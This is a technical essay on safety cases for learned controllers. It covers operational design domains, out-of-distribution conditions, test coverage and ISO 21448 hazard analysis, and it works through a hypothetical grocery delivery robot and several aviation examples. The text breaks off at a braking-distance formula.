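# Operational design domains and the analysis of unknowns in safety cases for learned controllers

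## Safety cases, operating context and learned controllers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations require one for systems such as nuclear plants, medical devices and air-traffic control. The definition includes the environment because the same machine can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The arguments in a safety case therefore hold only when their stated contexts hold, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) state in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

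The claims in a safety case depend on context assumptions, which are statements about the operating environment that the case takes as true. Many of these assumptions are now recorded in an operational design domain (ODD), which states the operating conditions a system is designed for. An ODD may cover weather, time of day, road types and many other conditions. The term comes from automated driving and is now also used in aviation.

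Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give two reasons why this dependence on context is manageable for most machines. Engineers can build physical parts to work across a stated range, with simple sensors to show when conditions fall outside it. A human operator also understands the surroundings roughly as the designers did, and can step in. They argue that neither reason applies to autonomous systems built on machine learning. A learned controller is a component that chooses a machine's actions based on training rather than hand-written rules. Nothing guarantees its behaviour in conditions absent from its training. The safety argument therefore relies more on the claim that such conditions will not arise, or that something will catch them if they do.

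### A delivery robot and its safety case

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries groceries along the pavements of one town district at walking pace. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through a closely related case, in which a simulated vehicle must deliver goods without hitting an obstacle.

The robot's ODD lists pavements and marked road crossings inside the district. The  surfaces are asphalt, concrete slabs, brick, gravel and timber decking, the weather conditions are dry, drizzle, heavy rain and fog, and the light levels are daylight, dusk and street lighting. The operator excludes snow, ice and Depot Lane, where lorries reverse across the pavement.

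The top safety claim is that the robot is acceptably safe to the people around it while it delivers goods within its ODD. Nobody can test this claim until "acceptably safe" is defined with numbers. Imrie and colleagues require a probability of at least 0.6 that their vehicle arrives before its energy runs out, and they require it to spend no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. A robot among pedestrians would need much stricter limits, especially for collisions.

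Engineers often draw safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation. Its rules stand in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a document from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. Context and assumption boxes hang from the side of goals and strategies. Part of the robot's diagram, in words, looks like this:

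- Goal 1: The robot is acceptably safe to the people around it while it delivers goods.
  - Context 1: The robot's ODD.
  - Strategy 1: Argument over each identified hazard.
    - Assumption 1: The analysts have identified all credible hazards.
    - Goal 2: The robot's rate of injurious collisions with pedestrians is below the agreed limit.
      - Solution 1: Results of simulated and street tests.
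    - Goal 3: The robot enters the roadway only at marked crossings.
      - Solution 2: Route logs and results of kerb tests.

Context 1 applies to the whole argument beneath Goal 1, so the test results in Solution 1 count as evidence only to the extent that the tests took place in the conditions that the ODD lists. Assumption 1 applies to everything beneath Strategy 1. The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". If the analysts missed a hazard, the conclusion can be false even if every test result is genuine.

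It is less clear what a context box commits anyone to. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, finds three possible readings. Applied to the robot, Context 1 might assert that the operator will use the robot in the conditions listed, a claim that someone has to check. It might only clarify which conditions Goal 1 is about, in which case it can be neither true nor false. Or it might point the reader to a document. On the clarifying reading, sending the robot out onto ice makes no statement in the safety case false, but the case no longer applies to the robot's operation. Graydon found that the notation's guidance at the time ruled out the first reading, because it forbade putting information that supports a claim into a context box.

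Graydon also describes a remedy by Hawkins and colleagues, who add a separate argument for confidence in the safety argument, including its context. For an insulin pump, this second argument covers whether the design document is the correct version and whether patients might alter the pump. Graydon reduces the approach to two implicit claims: that the item in the context box is what its name implies, and that it has every property the argument needs, which for an ODD means many properties.

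### Reinforcement learning, as far as the argument needs it

The robot's controller learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the robot is in a state, which here includes its position, speed, battery charge and sensor readings. It takes an action, such as setting a speed for each wheel, and moves to the next state. This move, called a transition, depends on physics and on what nearby people do. The designers assign a reward to each step, perhaps a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for touching somebody. Training produces a policy, written $\pi$, which maps observed states to actions.

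*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study on a mobile robot, gives the objective compactly:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k\right] \quad \text{subject to } s_{k+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_k, a_k)$$

Here $s_k$, $a_k$ and $r_k$ are the state, action and reward at step $k$, $\mathcal{M}$ is the transition, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. The policy will still output an action in a state that never comes up in training, but the objective does not constrain which one, because that state adds nothing to the total.

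Developers usually train in a simulator, since learning takes enormous numbers of steps and trial and error among real pedestrians would hurt people. The $\mathcal{M}$ used in training therefore describes the simulator rather than the street. For this reason, Imrie and colleagues ask that a simulator reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the policy the kind of input it will get in deployment. They also ask that training revisit states where appropriate. Safe reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adds limits on expected harm to the objective, still depends on the training environment, because the expectation is taken over that environment.

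Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that full assurance would mean exploring every pair of state and action. This is impractical for the vehicle of Imrie and colleagues, which has 48 range sensors. At ten coarse levels per sensor, the readings alone allow $10^{48}$ combinations, and even if physics excludes nearly all of them, too many remain to test one by one. Single pairs are also hard to judge. A swerve towards the kerb may be a mistake or may avoid a child, depending on what comes before and after. The evidence therefore has to come from whole journeys, each of which takes place in a particular environment.

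### Four claims about context

A safety case for the robot needs four things to be true of its context:

1. The stated domain describes where people will use the system.
2. The training and test evidence represents that domain.
3. The system or its operator notices departures in time.
4. The response to a departure is safe.

A departure here means that the robot has either left its ODD or met conditions that its training and tests did not cover.

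Whether the stated domain matches real use depends partly on foresight. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe many automated systems as working in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for each set of conditions. The environment also changes, so a district without electric scooters may have hundreds of them a year later. Owners can also deliberately take a system outside its stated domain. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that someone imports to Britain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) still calls defining an ODD challenging, and tries to derive one from data.

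Even when the description of the domain is correct, the evidence can fail to cover it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the population distribution, which is what occurs in the target domain, from the sample that developers have. The robot's developers have a simulator and perhaps three weeks of street tests from June, when the robot encountered no wet leaves.

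A departure from the assumed conditions is easy to detect when it can be measured with a thermometer, but no comparable instrument exists for detecting a crowd that moves unlike the crowds in training. Delays in detection also matter. If the run-time monitor, the component that checks whether the assumed conditions still hold, needs two seconds to raise an alarm, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres in that time, which is more than the width of many pavements.

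After the alarm a fallback takes over. The obvious fallback for a slow robot is to stop, but stopping is unsafe in some places, so a fallback needs its own context assumptions. An accident in Miami on 15 January 2026 illustrates this. Fox Business' *SEE IT* carries a witness's account of a delivery robot, owned by Coco Robotics, that sat motionless on railway tracks for about 15 minutes until a passenger train destroyed it. A delivery driver had already alerted the company, which told the outlet that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure. Its robots had crossed the same tracks several times a day for more than a year, according to the company's statement in The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*. On the company's account, the location was thoroughly familiar and the accident is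 not evidence against learned controllers.

The claims offer limited backup for one another, because a monitor that checks only the conditions listed in the ODD will also miss any condition the analysts left out.

### Three meanings of "unknown"

Engineers use the word "unknown" for at least three different situations, and a method that handles one may be useless for another.

An unknown unknown is a condition that matters to safety and that the analysts have not identified. Rueß and Burton describe previously unknown or even unknowable conditions, and call the resulting gaps in a specification "ontological" uncertainties. A police cordon is a plausible example for the robot. Landymore, in *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*, mentions delivery robots that drove through crime scenes, and analysts listing surfaces, weather and light could easily leave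 out a cordon. Any example, including this one, stops being an unknown unknown once someone has written it down.

An unseen combination consists of listed conditions that never occurred together in training or testing. Suppose the developers add four densities of foot traffic and three bands of slope to the robot's five surfaces, four kinds of weather and three light levels. That makes 720 combinations. Five well-chosen test runs can include every listed condition at least once and leave 715 combinations untried. Most of these are probably harmless, but wet timber on a steep slope at dusk, with a crowd coming the other way, might not be.

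The remaining situation is a condition that people know about but the model has never encountered. The map includes the footbridge, which has timber decking, but the simulator contains no timber. Hodge and colleagues give the similar example of a rare traffic sign that the model may not learn because it appears in only a few training images.

Someone comparing the ODD with the training log could find the missing timber in an afternoon, and could find the 715 combinations with a spreadsheet. The police cordon appears in neither document, so it can be found only by searching beyond them or through an incident.

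### Outside the domain and out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means differing from the data or dynamics seen in training. For a learned policy, the dynamics matter as much as the data. Nightfall changes a robot's camera images, while worn tyres change how the robot moves, even though every image may still look normal.

"Out of distribution" and "outside the ODD" mean different things. The ODD is a boundary that people define in words, while the training distribution is whatever the training happened to contain. Usage can blur the difference. Hodge and colleagues apply "OOD" to both, although their diagram separates the regions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as two conditions on a learned component's inputs.

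The robot can leave its ODD while staying within its training distribution, and vice versa. On the timber footbridge it is inside its ODD but out of distribution. A monitor that checks the surface against the list raises no alarm, because timber is on the list. On a quiet morning, Depot Lane is outside the ODD but entirely in distribution, because the developers built their simulator from a scan of the whole town and the policy has driven down that lane thousands of times, though without lorries. A detector that compares sensor readings with training data would raise no alarm there until a lorry started to reverse, whereas a simple map check would raise one at the corner.

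Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images with the geometric part of their ODD, a cone of permitted positions and attitudes on approach. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, lay inside it, and they removed the others before training. Without this comparison, more than a third of the training images would have been outside the ODD.

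They also corrupted test images with blur, noise, fog and brightness changes but left the recorded position and attitude unchanged. Their ODD monitor reads only position and attitude, so it could not detect the corruption. The written ODD requires clear weather, so the foggy images fall outside it, but the monitor could not check that condition. The written ODD does not mention camera noise, so noisy images can satisfy every listed condition and still look unlike anything in training.

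Neither boundary determines whether the model's output is correct. Dario and colleagues use "model scope" for the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Their runway detector made an error on about 20% of the uncorrupted test images. The error rate was only 24% with the lightest fog but 82% with the heaviest noise, though both corruptions count as OOD. A policy's scope is probably even harder to map, because its errors may show only over a journey, while this detector's errors show in a single image.

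People describe an operating domain in human terms, but a model works on arrays of numbers. Because of this mismatch, Ryan and McDermid think that refining the human description can create false confidence, and they would rather put the effort into probing the trained model to find out where it works. Their position paper includes no experiment, and they are unsure how feasible the idea is.

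## Writing down the operational design domain

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that defines the vocabulary of automated driving. The 2021 version, as quoted by Ryan and McDermid, defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Its examples are limits on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

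Under this definition, an ODD belongs to a feature, so a car that can both cruise on motorways and park itself has two ODDs. An ODD also records the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for. A manufacturer can truthfully state that it designed a feature for rain even if the feature performs badly in rain, so the rest of the safety case has to establish whether the feature works in those conditions.

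### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

SAE's definition does not prescribe a format for the ODD. BSI, the British national standards body, published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both arrange operating conditions in a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types and junctions, environmental conditions include weather and light, and dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides into attributes, and the writer of the ODD states which values or ranges of each are permitted and which are excluded.

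The grocery robot's ODD might look like this in that form:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | Pavements and marked crossings in the district | Depot Lane, all other roadway |
| Scenery | Surface | Asphalt, concrete slabs, brick, gravel, timber decking | Any other surface |
| Scenery | Slope | Up to 8%, in three bands | Steeper slopes |
| Environment | Weather | Dry, drizzle, heavy rain, fog with at least 20 m visibility | Snow, ice, air below 3 °C |
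| Environment | Light | Daylight, dusk, street lighting | Unlit paths at night |
| Dynamic elements | Foot traffic | Up to one person per 2 m², in four bands | Denser crowds |
| Dynamic elements | Robot's speed | Up to 1.5 m/s | Higher speeds |

To write the table, the operator has to make some decisions that a looser description would hide. A thermometer can't detect ice, so the operator adds a temperature limit as a proxy. The limit will keep the robot indoors on many mornings when it would be safe outside, and it will still allow the robot out when the air is at 4 °C and a puddle in the shade is frozen.

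Separate ranges also cannot express how conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* distinguishes an ODD's taxonomy (its parameters and their ranges) from its ontology (the relations between them). For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The robot's operator might add a rule that excludes timber decking in the steepest slope band in rain or drizzle. This rule would take some thought to devise, and would remove 24 of the 720 combinations of surface, weather, light, foot traffic and slope.

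An ODD table also leaves some conditions unlisted, such as forty hire scooters left along one pavement. If unlisted conditions count as permitted, the ODD includes every hazard that the analysts failed to think of. The robot could hardly operate if they were excluded, because every street contains something that no table lists. In practice, operators have to treat most unlisted conditions as permitted, so the ODD includes conditions that nobody examined.

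### A data-centred description for aircraft

ODDs for road vehicles usually lead to scenarios, such as a night drive in rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the data that a learned component will receive. It groups the parameters of an ODD under three headings. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft and properties of the input, such as image blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters state which faults and how much wear the component has to tolerate. The robot's table has no system health parameters, so it doesn't specify whether a robot with worn tyres or a dead range sensor is still inside its ODD.

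Aviation engineers pass requirements down from the aircraft to its parts, and Kaakai and colleagues treat operating conditions the same way. The aircraft has an operational domain, and part of that domain becomes the ODD of the machine-learning constituent, which is the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The model has its own ODD, which is often smaller than the constituent's.

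Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft should be able to fly. They express airspeed as a Mach number, its ratio to the local speed of sound. A constituent for take-off covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If nobody meant to exclude them, a requirement is missing and the domain in actual operation reaches Mach 0.5.

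Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that such a component can meet. The examples below are relative to the model's ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Example | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225, 14,000 ft | Correct generalisation from training data to new data |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Correct behaviour, monitoring of extreme values, a fallback |
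| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4, 0 ft | The same measures as for an edge case |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner outside the intended function | Mach 0, 15,000 ft, where no runway exists | Exclusion from training |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4, 1,300 ft below sea level | A barrier in front of the model, review of service records |
| Inlier | Moved inside the ODD by a data error | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft | Cross-checks against independent inputs |
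| Novelty | Inside only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3, 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air | A thorough search for parameters, checks on output range |

The category depends on which component's ODD applies. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent around it, whose ODD extends 1,300 feet lower. This difference matters for the design because the surrounding software has to handle inputs that the model must never receive.

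Novelty is the category closest to an unknown unknown. The ODD in the example lists only Mach number and altitude. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air. The model therefore receives two numbers that look ordinary and returns an answer suited to other conditions. (The figures are only illustrative: to turn Mach 0.3 into 0.225 by temperature alone, the air would have to be about 78% hotter on the absolute scale.)

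Kaakai and colleagues note that a run-time monitor may be unable to detect novelty data. If engineers had known how to detect such data, they would have made the relevant feature a parameter of the ODD. An October morning with wet leaves on brick would be such a case for the robot, because conditions meet every row of its table but the wheels slip. Once somebody adds a row for leaf cover, that morning becomes either an ordinary case or an exclusion. The scheme lets engineers record such a discovery but contains no procedure for making one. It is also a set of definitions rather than a tested method, and Kaakai and colleagues expect its validation to depend largely on agreement within an industry committee and later endorsement by regulators.

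### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts may not know how the parameters of a complicated environment depend on each other. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), draws the boundary around recorded operation instead. Each record is a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are parameters such as altitude and vertical speed. After removing duplicates, the method places a smooth bump on each of the $N$ remaining points and combines the bumps into one score:

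$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The score $\alpha_i$ is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. If a new condition $x$ scores 0.6 from one record and 0.5 from another, the combined score $\alpha(x)$ is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition counts as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$.

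The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of each bump. It is diagonal, which means that the method ignores local correlations between parameters. Its entries are

$$\sigma_{kk}^{(i)}=(\kappa-\lambda)\exp(-\eta\, d_{ik})+\lambda$$

where $d_{ik}$ is the distance along parameter $k$ to the nearest other record, and $\lambda$ is a tiny lower limit. The constants come from the data. With $\tilde d$ as the median distance between nearest neighbours, $\eta = 1/\tilde d$ and $\kappa = \tilde d^{\,2}\ln N$. For 1,000 records, a bump in a crowded region is therefore about 2.6 typical gaps wide, which is enough to join up with its neighbours. An isolated record gets a much narrower bump, on the reasoning that one visit to a remote condition says little about the conditions around it.

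Developers may also have records of conditions known to lie outside the domain. If such a point scores above a set limit, the method shrinks the bump that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until every known outside point is below the limit. Last, the developers score some inside records they have held back, and choose the threshold $\zeta$ so that a future inside record has at most a chosen chance, say 10%, of scoring below it. With 999 held-back records, they set the threshold at the 100th lowest score. The guarantee assumes that future records come from the same process as the held-back ones. It limits only how often inside records are wrongly excluded, not how much unsafe territory the boundary lets in.

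In tests on artificial domains with known boundaries, the method did much better than the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. For a banana-shaped domain, the derived region had an overlap of 0.775 with the true one (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.338 for the hull. Several standard statistical estimators ranked points slightly better than the new method in two dimensions, so its advantage is more that it gives the same boundary every time from the same data. In a sparse five-dimensional test with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. The threshold is calibrated partly to prevent this.

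The aviation test used simulated aircraft collision avoidance, with 622,110 records for a system that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for one that gives horizontal advice. Both systems have a known ODD to compare against. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the calibrated threshold it recognised only 59% of the inside points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD. A separate test cut out a dangerous region, with little vertical separation and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in that region, while the new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given points from the region as counterexamples.

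These errors are mostly on the cautious side, but only relative to the recorded data. The derived ODD includes unsafe conditions that are common in the data and excludes safe conditions that never came up. The paper presents the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case. For the robot, three weeks of logs from June would give a boundary that reflects only June conditions. The method also cannot add a dimension that nobody recorded. Without data on leaf cover, the brick pavement in October would fall among the June points, and Kaakai's novelty problem would remain.

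### What the European aviation regulator asks for

In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the parameters of the learned component's ODD and trace them to those of the wider system. The component's parameter ranges may depend on each other. They are often narrower than the system's ranges, but in exceptional cases they can be wider if that improves the model's performance. Experts in both the system and the learned component should then review whether the parameters, ranges and interdependencies are correct and complete. Applicants must also collect data in accordance with the ODD. While developing the model, they should pay attention to edge cases, corner cases, outliers, inliers and novelties, terms that Kaakai and colleagues also use.

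These objectives are not yet a definitive way to show compliance, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds little guidance in them on how to turn assumptions about the system into an ODD for the learned part. They also predate EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning, which appears in a proposed third issue that EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The proposed issue also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA's guidance is not binding for a grocery robot, but few regulators have described what they want from an ODD in such detail.

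Expert review is a reasonable check on parameters that experts know about. Completeness in the stronger sense also means covering what nobody has thought of, and for that, expert review relies on the reviewers' foresight alone. EASA's other demand, for the space inside the boundary, is "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" to the necessary level of completeness, as quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that EASA has not determined how to demonstrate that level.

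### Counting the combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with five values each. A test run fixes one value of every attribute, so the number of different runs is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

At one run per minute, working through them would take more than eighteen years. A common economy is pairwise coverage, which requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes occur together in at least one run. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes out of ten, and each choice has 25 pairs of values:

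$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Each run covers 45 pairs of values, so covering every pair takes at least 25 runs and in practice a few dozen. The robot's five attributes have 720 combinations of values and 143 pairs, which take at least 20 runs to cover.

If a failure depends on just two conditions, such as gravel and heavy rain, a pairwise set of runs will include a run with both. The failure may still not appear in that run, because pedestrians behave differently each time and another condition may mask the fault. For example, a crowd may keep the robot too slow to skid.

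Pairwise coverage leaves most larger combinations untested. Ten attributes with five values each produce 15,000 triples. Fifty runs cover at most 6,000 of them, so at least 60% are never tested, and the untested share is larger for groups of four. Wet timber on a steep slope at dusk with a crowd approaching is a combination of five values, and a complete pairwise set for the robot can easily omit it. Pairwise coverage also does not test the order in which conditions arrive, such as a dry hour followed by sudden rain, or any attribute missing from the list.

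Testing conditions only in pairs is justified when most failures depend on just one or two conditions. This may not be true of a learned controller, because its policy computes each action from all of its inputs at once, and nothing in training limits it to reacting to two conditions at a time. Developers who rely on pairwise coverage for a learned controller therefore need separate evidence that its failures depend on so few conditions, for instance from a sample of runs with random combinations of three or more.

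Stefani and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They divide each parameter into intervals and require at least one test point in every combination of intervals, after removing combinations that cannot occur or do not matter. Their case is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that gives vertical advice to pilots. Its five variables are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. They divide into

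$$100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 60 \times 9 = 55{,}296{,}000$$

combinations. Fixing the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice reduces this to 192,000. Physics then removes more. A conflict means a vertical separation below 100 feet, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With $\tau$ seconds left, only relative altitudes up to

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\; 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)\ \text{feet}$$

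can still lead to a conflict. At six seconds the limit is 420 feet. Stefani and colleagues also drop encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, and 76,416 combinations remain.

Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but those rows fell into only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6%. Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had served other purposes, but a developer who reported only the number of rows would have made the coverage seem much higher. The analysis also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn directly into new tests.

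Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but two of its cuts to the test space add context assumptions that belong in the safety case. The largest cut, 99.7%, comes from fixing or ignoring two variables, and it is valid only while other aircraft fly level and the previous advice doesn't affect which advice is right next. Leaving out cases where aircraft are moving apart also carries some risk, because a faulty system could advise one of them to turn back towards the other.

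A combination counts as covered once a single test point falls in it, regardless of what the system did there, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient. They also point out that coverage applies to the ODD's parameters, not the network's internal representation, where two similar inputs can end up far apart. Their standard also weights rare and common encounters equally, so it does not show how likely the untested conditions are.

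### A boundary in whose terms?

Ryan and McDermid object to relying on a human description because the ODD's parameters differ from the network's representation. Developers give fog a row in the ODD because it makes driving hard for humans, and they collect data and plan tests row by row. But the inputs that the trained model handles badly may not correspond to any row, so developers could fill the entire grid with successful tests and still miss a region of failure that spans parts of several rows.

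Ryan and McDermid illustrate the mismatch with an image classifier that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the March 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each time it lost information about their path. In Ryan and McDermid's view, a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes".

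The proposed probing would follow an initial design based on the human description of the domain. Safety engineers would compare the written domain with the one the probing finds and look for a measure elsewhere in the system to cover each gap. They would retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else deals with it more effectively. Monitors would check for departures from the domain the model has in effect learned.

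The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives the diagnosis some support. Light fog, which their written ODD excluded, made the detector only slightly worse, while heavy camera noise, which the ODD did not mention, made it fail on most images. Because the fog was light and the noise heavy, the experiment does not show which hazard is worse, but it does show that a written ODD can omit a condition that greatly affects a model's performance.

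Ryan and McDermid admit that it is much less clear whether the remedy would work. The interrogators would need to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is hard for a policy's single actions. They would have to search the model's input space, which for a controller with dozens of range sensors is far larger than the grid of ODD values. They would then have to translate their findings into conditions in the street, which Ryan and McDermid call a substantial challenge. A retrained model may have a different domain, so they would have to repeat some of this work after each update.

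The objection also has limited force against refining the ODD. In the flight-envelope example, the problem came from air temperature, a condition that is easy to name, and adding it as a parameter would solve the problem. Ryan and McDermid's case is strongest when a model fails on inputs that share no feature a person could name. How often learned controllers fail this way is an empirical question.

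Even a complete map of the model's domain would not replace a written operational design domain. A dispatcher has to decide in the morning whether to send the robots out, using a weather forecast and a list of closed streets. Regulators are in a similar position, and in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests that they ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for. An answer in terms of regions of sensor space would be useless to both the dispatcher and the regulator, because neither could check it before the system starts work.

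Ryan and McDermid's own procedure starts from a human description and ends with a refined one for use in safety analysis, so the disagreement is mainly about where to put the effort. The written ODD can set the outer limit on deployment, and probing can then identify conditions to exclude from it. If the robot's developers find that its policy fails on wet timber at dusk, the operator can exclude those conditions. If they find failures that nobody can describe in such terms, amending the ODD will not prevent them, and the developers will have to change the policy or rely on a monitor that reads the same sensor data.

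## Searching for unknown conditions by hazard analysis

To find conditions missing from an operational design domain, engineers use hazard analysis, a family of structured methods for working out how a system could cause harm. For automated road vehicles, the main framework is ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles. The older ISO 26262 deals with hazards from parts that deviate from their specification. ISO 21448 is more relevant to learned controllers because they can cause an accident while every part works as built.

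### Known, unknown and hazardous scenarios

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency does harm only when something in the surroundings, called a triggering condition, activates it. Suppose the grocery robot measures its speed by counting wheel turns. On wet leaves the wheels can lock and slide, so the robot registers a stop while it is still moving. The insufficiency is the method of measuring speed, the leaves are the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is the failure to stop. Harm also requires a person in the way. Developers build test scenarios by combining a triggering condition with an operational situation, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025).

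The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the robot's developers at the end of June, the four classes might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dry brick in daylight | Wet timber on the steepest slopes |
| Unknown | A row of hire scooters that the robot would pass safely | Wet leaves on brick |

Developers aim to shrink the class of unknown hazardous scenarios, which they can do by discovering these scenarios or by improving the robot so that the scenarios are no longer hazardous. But retraining can also make a safe scenario hazardous, even if nothing in the street changes, because whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the robot.

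The line between known and unknown is just as movable. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, find no objective definition of it, since a manufacturer and a testing body may each have their own database of known scenarios. Similarly, the district's street cleaners may know about leaves on brick when the developer does not. For their study, Birkemeyer and colleagues count a scenario as known if it comes from real observations, an existing database or expert design. Under that rule, an unseen combination of conditions can be an unknown scenario even when each condition is in the ODD.

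The standard turns the search into a loop, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima set out clause by clause:

1. Specify the system and its ODD (Clause 5).
2. Identify hazards, rate them and set criteria for acceptable risk (Clause 6).
3. Identify functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and estimate the risk from them (Clause 7).
4. Modify the system whenever a step shows too much risk (Clause 8).
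5. Plan the tests (Clause 9), test known hazardous scenarios (Clause 10) and explore for unknown ones (Clause 11).
6. Evaluate the residual risk before release (Clause 12).
7. Look for new problems during operation and feed them back into the process (Clause 13).

If a robot slides on leaves in October, the incident report enters the process at step 7 and leads back to step 3. The developers might then fit another speed sensor, and the operator might exclude leaf-covered pavements. Before releasing the robot, the developers had to judge that it was unlikely enough to meet an unknown hazardous scenario. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

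### Working through a list of conditions

The simplest method is to take a catalogue of conditions and work out how each would affect the machine. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, did this for the emergency brake of SPIDER, a mobile robot with four lidars (laser range scanners). They began with a clear day, dry asphalt and one stationary obstacle. They then added one condition at a time from a database based on an annex of ISO 21448 and a BSI standard, and asked how it would affect sensing, perception algorithms, decisions and actuation. For example, heavy fog might look like an object and cause false braking, and heavy rain might make the road slippery.

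The rain example can be checked with their formula for the distance at which the brake must activate:

$$d_{\min}=v\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b}$$

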